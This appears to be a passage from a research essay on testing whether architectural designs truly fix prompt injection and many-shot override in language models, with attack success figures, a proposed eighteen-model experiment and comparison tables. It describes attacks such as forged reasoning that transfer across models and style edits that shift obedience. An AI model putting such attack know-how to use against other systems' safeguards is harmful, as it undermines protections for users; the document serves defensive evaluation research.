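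Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs, which plan before reading untrusted text, out of their tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. An architectural fix should make attacks fail this way, at least on tasks where the plan doesn't depend on untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing such designs on tasks where the plan does depend on it.

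An attack may fail only because the attacker was weak. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.1% for attempts of that kind, but not for other kinds. Successful attacks can also be misleading. If a design is meant to stop a model from following instructions in web pages, a jailbreak by the user doesn't show that it failed. An attack that requires the weights may not matter for a closed model, although it can reveal a weakness that someone later finds another way to exploit.

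### Overrides that nobody trained against

A fix should work about as well on unfamiliar kinds of override as on familiar ones, while a patch should do noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. Penman's results allow a rough comparison. On the separation test, which resembles the overlays' training data, the share of planted requests that the model answered fell from 71.7% to 1.2%, a factor of about 60. On TensorTrust, whose human-written attacks don't resemble the training data, the rate fell from 35.3% to 6.4%, a factor of 5.5. The protection clearly transfers, but it is weaker on unfamiliar attacks. TensorTrust may also be harder, so the difference between the two factors may not come entirely from a failure to generalise.

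A newly invented attack is a good test because developers haven't trained against it. The forged reasoning attack from Ye and colleagues worked on other developers' models as well as OpenAI's. Without adjustment, it succeeded 92% of the time against GLM-4.6, 84% against Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% against MiniMax-M2. We would expect this result if developers had trained against familiar attacks and left a common cause in place.

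Designers should say in advance which class of failures they expect to remove. Otherwise they can call any failure an exception after seeing the results. A design meant to prevent role confusion might reasonably exclude many-shot attacks typed by a user, but it should cover an instruction in a calendar entry even if training used only emails.

Testers can't easily be sure that an override is new to a model. Pretraining data contains discussions of many attacks, and two attacks with different wording may share an obvious feature. A model may also refuse a new attack only because the prompt looks strange, so testers should include harmless prompts with the same unusual features. They should also vary the format in case the good behaviour is conditional, as the bad behaviour was in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

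### Does the model read the label?

A model whose design fixes role confusion should identify a text's role by its label, even when the style suggests another role. Role probes can check this, and Ye and colleagues suggest using them to evaluate defences. In a fixed model, a command in a web page should register internally as tool output, even if it is written like a user's message. In a patched model, the command might still register as user text, and the model might refuse it because it recognises the attack.

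Small changes to the style of forged reasoning give a finer version of the test. For gpt-oss-20b, replacing one characteristic phrase lowered the forgeries' probe score from 79% to 65% and their success rate from 61% to 42%. Rewriting the clipped sentences as ordinary prose lowered the probe score to 42% and the success rate to 26%. If a model identified roles only by their labels, none of these edits should affect either figure.

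Current hybrids probably don't pass this test either. Ye and colleagues found that style outweighed tags in four models, one of which was from Nvidia's Nemotron-3 family, whose Nano version is a hybrid.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, as tests of ISE's role offsets suggest. It would also trivially detect an added role mark, because the mark is part of the input. Changing the mark but not the words, as Zverev and colleagues did with ASIDE, is more informative.

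This test says little about override by example, which correct labels needn't prevent.

### Larger models, longer contexts and more training

An improvement that depends on a model being small, or on its exact weights, is probably a patch. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper many-shot curves, so resistance in a small model may partly reflect its weaker learning. Conversely, Li's cross-attention design differed clearly from its control only in the larger model. Li points out that the larger experiment also changed the model family, tokenizer and training settings, so size may not be the reason.

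Testing longer contexts is a simple check, since a curve that is flat up to 48 examples may start to fall at 500. Testers should first train the model to use the full context length. Otherwise, it may seem robust only because it uses the distant part of the prompt poorly.

Further fine-tuning is a harder test, and patches often fail it. Li's LoRA fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 8B far more vulnerable to many-shot attacks. It also lowered the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 85% to 77%, so it damaged more than safety. If an architectural change is a fix, ordinary fine-tuning should harm the changed model much less than it harms the control.

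No learned component could survive every kind of fine-tuning. For example, a developer could presumably train a role-marked model to obey orders in marked text. A fairer test is to fine-tune both the model being tested and the control on the same ordinary, harmless data. Penman trained the overlays for one fixed set of weights, so they may need retraining if a developer later changes those weights.

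### A model that ignores its context

The preference-trained model in Penman's experiment shows why usefulness matters. Its separation score was 95.4%, but its usefulness score was only 14.7%. The separation score counts only requests that the model carries out when they appear as instructions, so for this model it covered a small fraction of the test. PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

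An architectural fix should leave the model able to use text it must not obey. When Penman tested this with the overlays on, the model copied all 500 test passages without an error and answered questions about marked passages almost as well as before. This is good evidence that the overlays didn't work by hiding the text.

For override by example, the equivalent check is whether the model still learns from harmless examples. Researchers can measure one exponent for harmful patterns and another for harmless ones. Suppose both are 0.5 in a transformer. A new architecture that lowers both to 0.25 has only made the model learn more slowly from examples in general. The change is selective if it lowers the harmful exponent to 0.25 and leaves the other at 0.5.

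The harmless tasks, such as learning a blunt tone, have to be similar enough to the harmful ones, or the test will miss losses that users would notice.

### An experiment that could settle it

A single experiment could apply nearly all of these tests. It would compare a transformer, a hybrid and a diffusion model, each with and without role marks from the start of pretraining. Three training runs of each version would produce eighteen models.

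It would be sensible to train models of 3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each, since Kariyappa and Suh found clear differences between role-marked designs in a model of 3 billion. One run would take about 5.4 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is nearly 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed, or about 68,000 chip-hours for all eighteen runs. A context of 32,000 tokens would fit about 256 examples. The researchers could then retrain any promising design at 8 billion parameters to see whether the result holds.

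All the models would be trained on the same text, including documents in which a request is sometimes obeyed and sometimes only quoted. The marked models would receive each token's role as a separate signal at every layer, and the unmarked models would receive ordinary role tags. An extra run with randomly assigned marks would show whether any effect comes from the information in the marks or only from the added parameters. Every model would then get the same safety training, which would exclude several kinds of planted instruction and all many-shot attacks.

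Equal training may not produce equally capable models. A diffusion model might predict text less well than a transformer after the same number of tokens, and then resist misaligned examples in its prompt because it learns poorly from examples in general. Researchers should therefore save each model at several stages of training and compare the architectures twice, once after equal training and once using versions that learn equally well from harmless examples.

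For override by example, researchers would measure the harmful and harmless curves from 1 to 256 examples. Diffusion models give only an estimated bound on the probability of a whole reply, not an exact value, so the researchers would also have to count the harmful replies each model writes. For override by instruction, they would put the same instructions under different roles and in different styles, then give automated and human attackers equal budgets against every model. People should check a sample of the automated judges' verdicts, because Nasr and colleagues found that these judges can be fooled.

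The table gives the main comparisons. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, and the researchers should fix them before seeing any results.

| Question | Comparison | Evidence of a fix | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is attention responsible for override by example? | Transformer and hybrid, both unmarked | The hybrid's harmful curve levels off in every run, and its harmless curve doesn't | Both curves change together, or neither does |
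| Does writing out of order help? | Transformer and diffusion model, both unmarked | Harmful replies stop increasing while harmless learning continues | Harmful replies keep increasing with more examples |
| Do role marks stop override by instruction? | Marked and unmarked versions of each design | Untrained and adaptive attacks succeed under 0.1% of the time, and changing the mark alone reverses obedience | Style still changes obedience, or persistent attackers still succeed |
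| Do role marks stop override by example? | The same versions, with examples in documents and in the user's text | The harmful curve levels off wherever the examples appear | The marks help only when the examples are in documents |

A negative result for the hybrid wouldn't fully rule out attention as the cause, because a hybrid still uses some attention. Adding a smaller transformer and a pure state space model, both with 1 billion parameters, would test that case with fairly little compute. If all the unmarked designs had similar curves, the cause would probably be learning from context in general, as the theorem by Wolf and colleagues suggests.

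### How the existing designs have done

Existing studies provide only some of this evidence. In the table below, "mixed" means results differ between models or tests, and a dash means none of the studies behind that row measured it. "By design" means a guarantee about the surrounding software covers the case, but only for planted orders and within the guarantee's limits. The entry for state space models under adaptive attack concerns erased memory, not misbehaviour. The hybrids' entry under examples comes from harmless facts that shifted Qwen3-Next's persona, not from a many-shot attack.

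| Design | Matched control | More examples | Adaptive attack | Untrained overrides | Role read from label | Scale, length, fine-tuning | Usefulness and learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State space models | Inconclusive | — | Failed | — | — | — | Mixed |
| Hybrids | — | Failed | Failed | — | Failed in one model | — | Passed |
| Diffusion models | — | — | Failed | Failed | — | — | — |
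| Role marks inside the model | Mostly passed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | — | Mostly passed |
| Safety training alone | Passed | Mixed | Failed | Mixed | Failed | Failed | Mixed |
| Isolation, such as CaMeL and FIDES | Passed | Not covered | By design | By design | By design | — | Mixed |
| Objective-driven AI and Scientist AI | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
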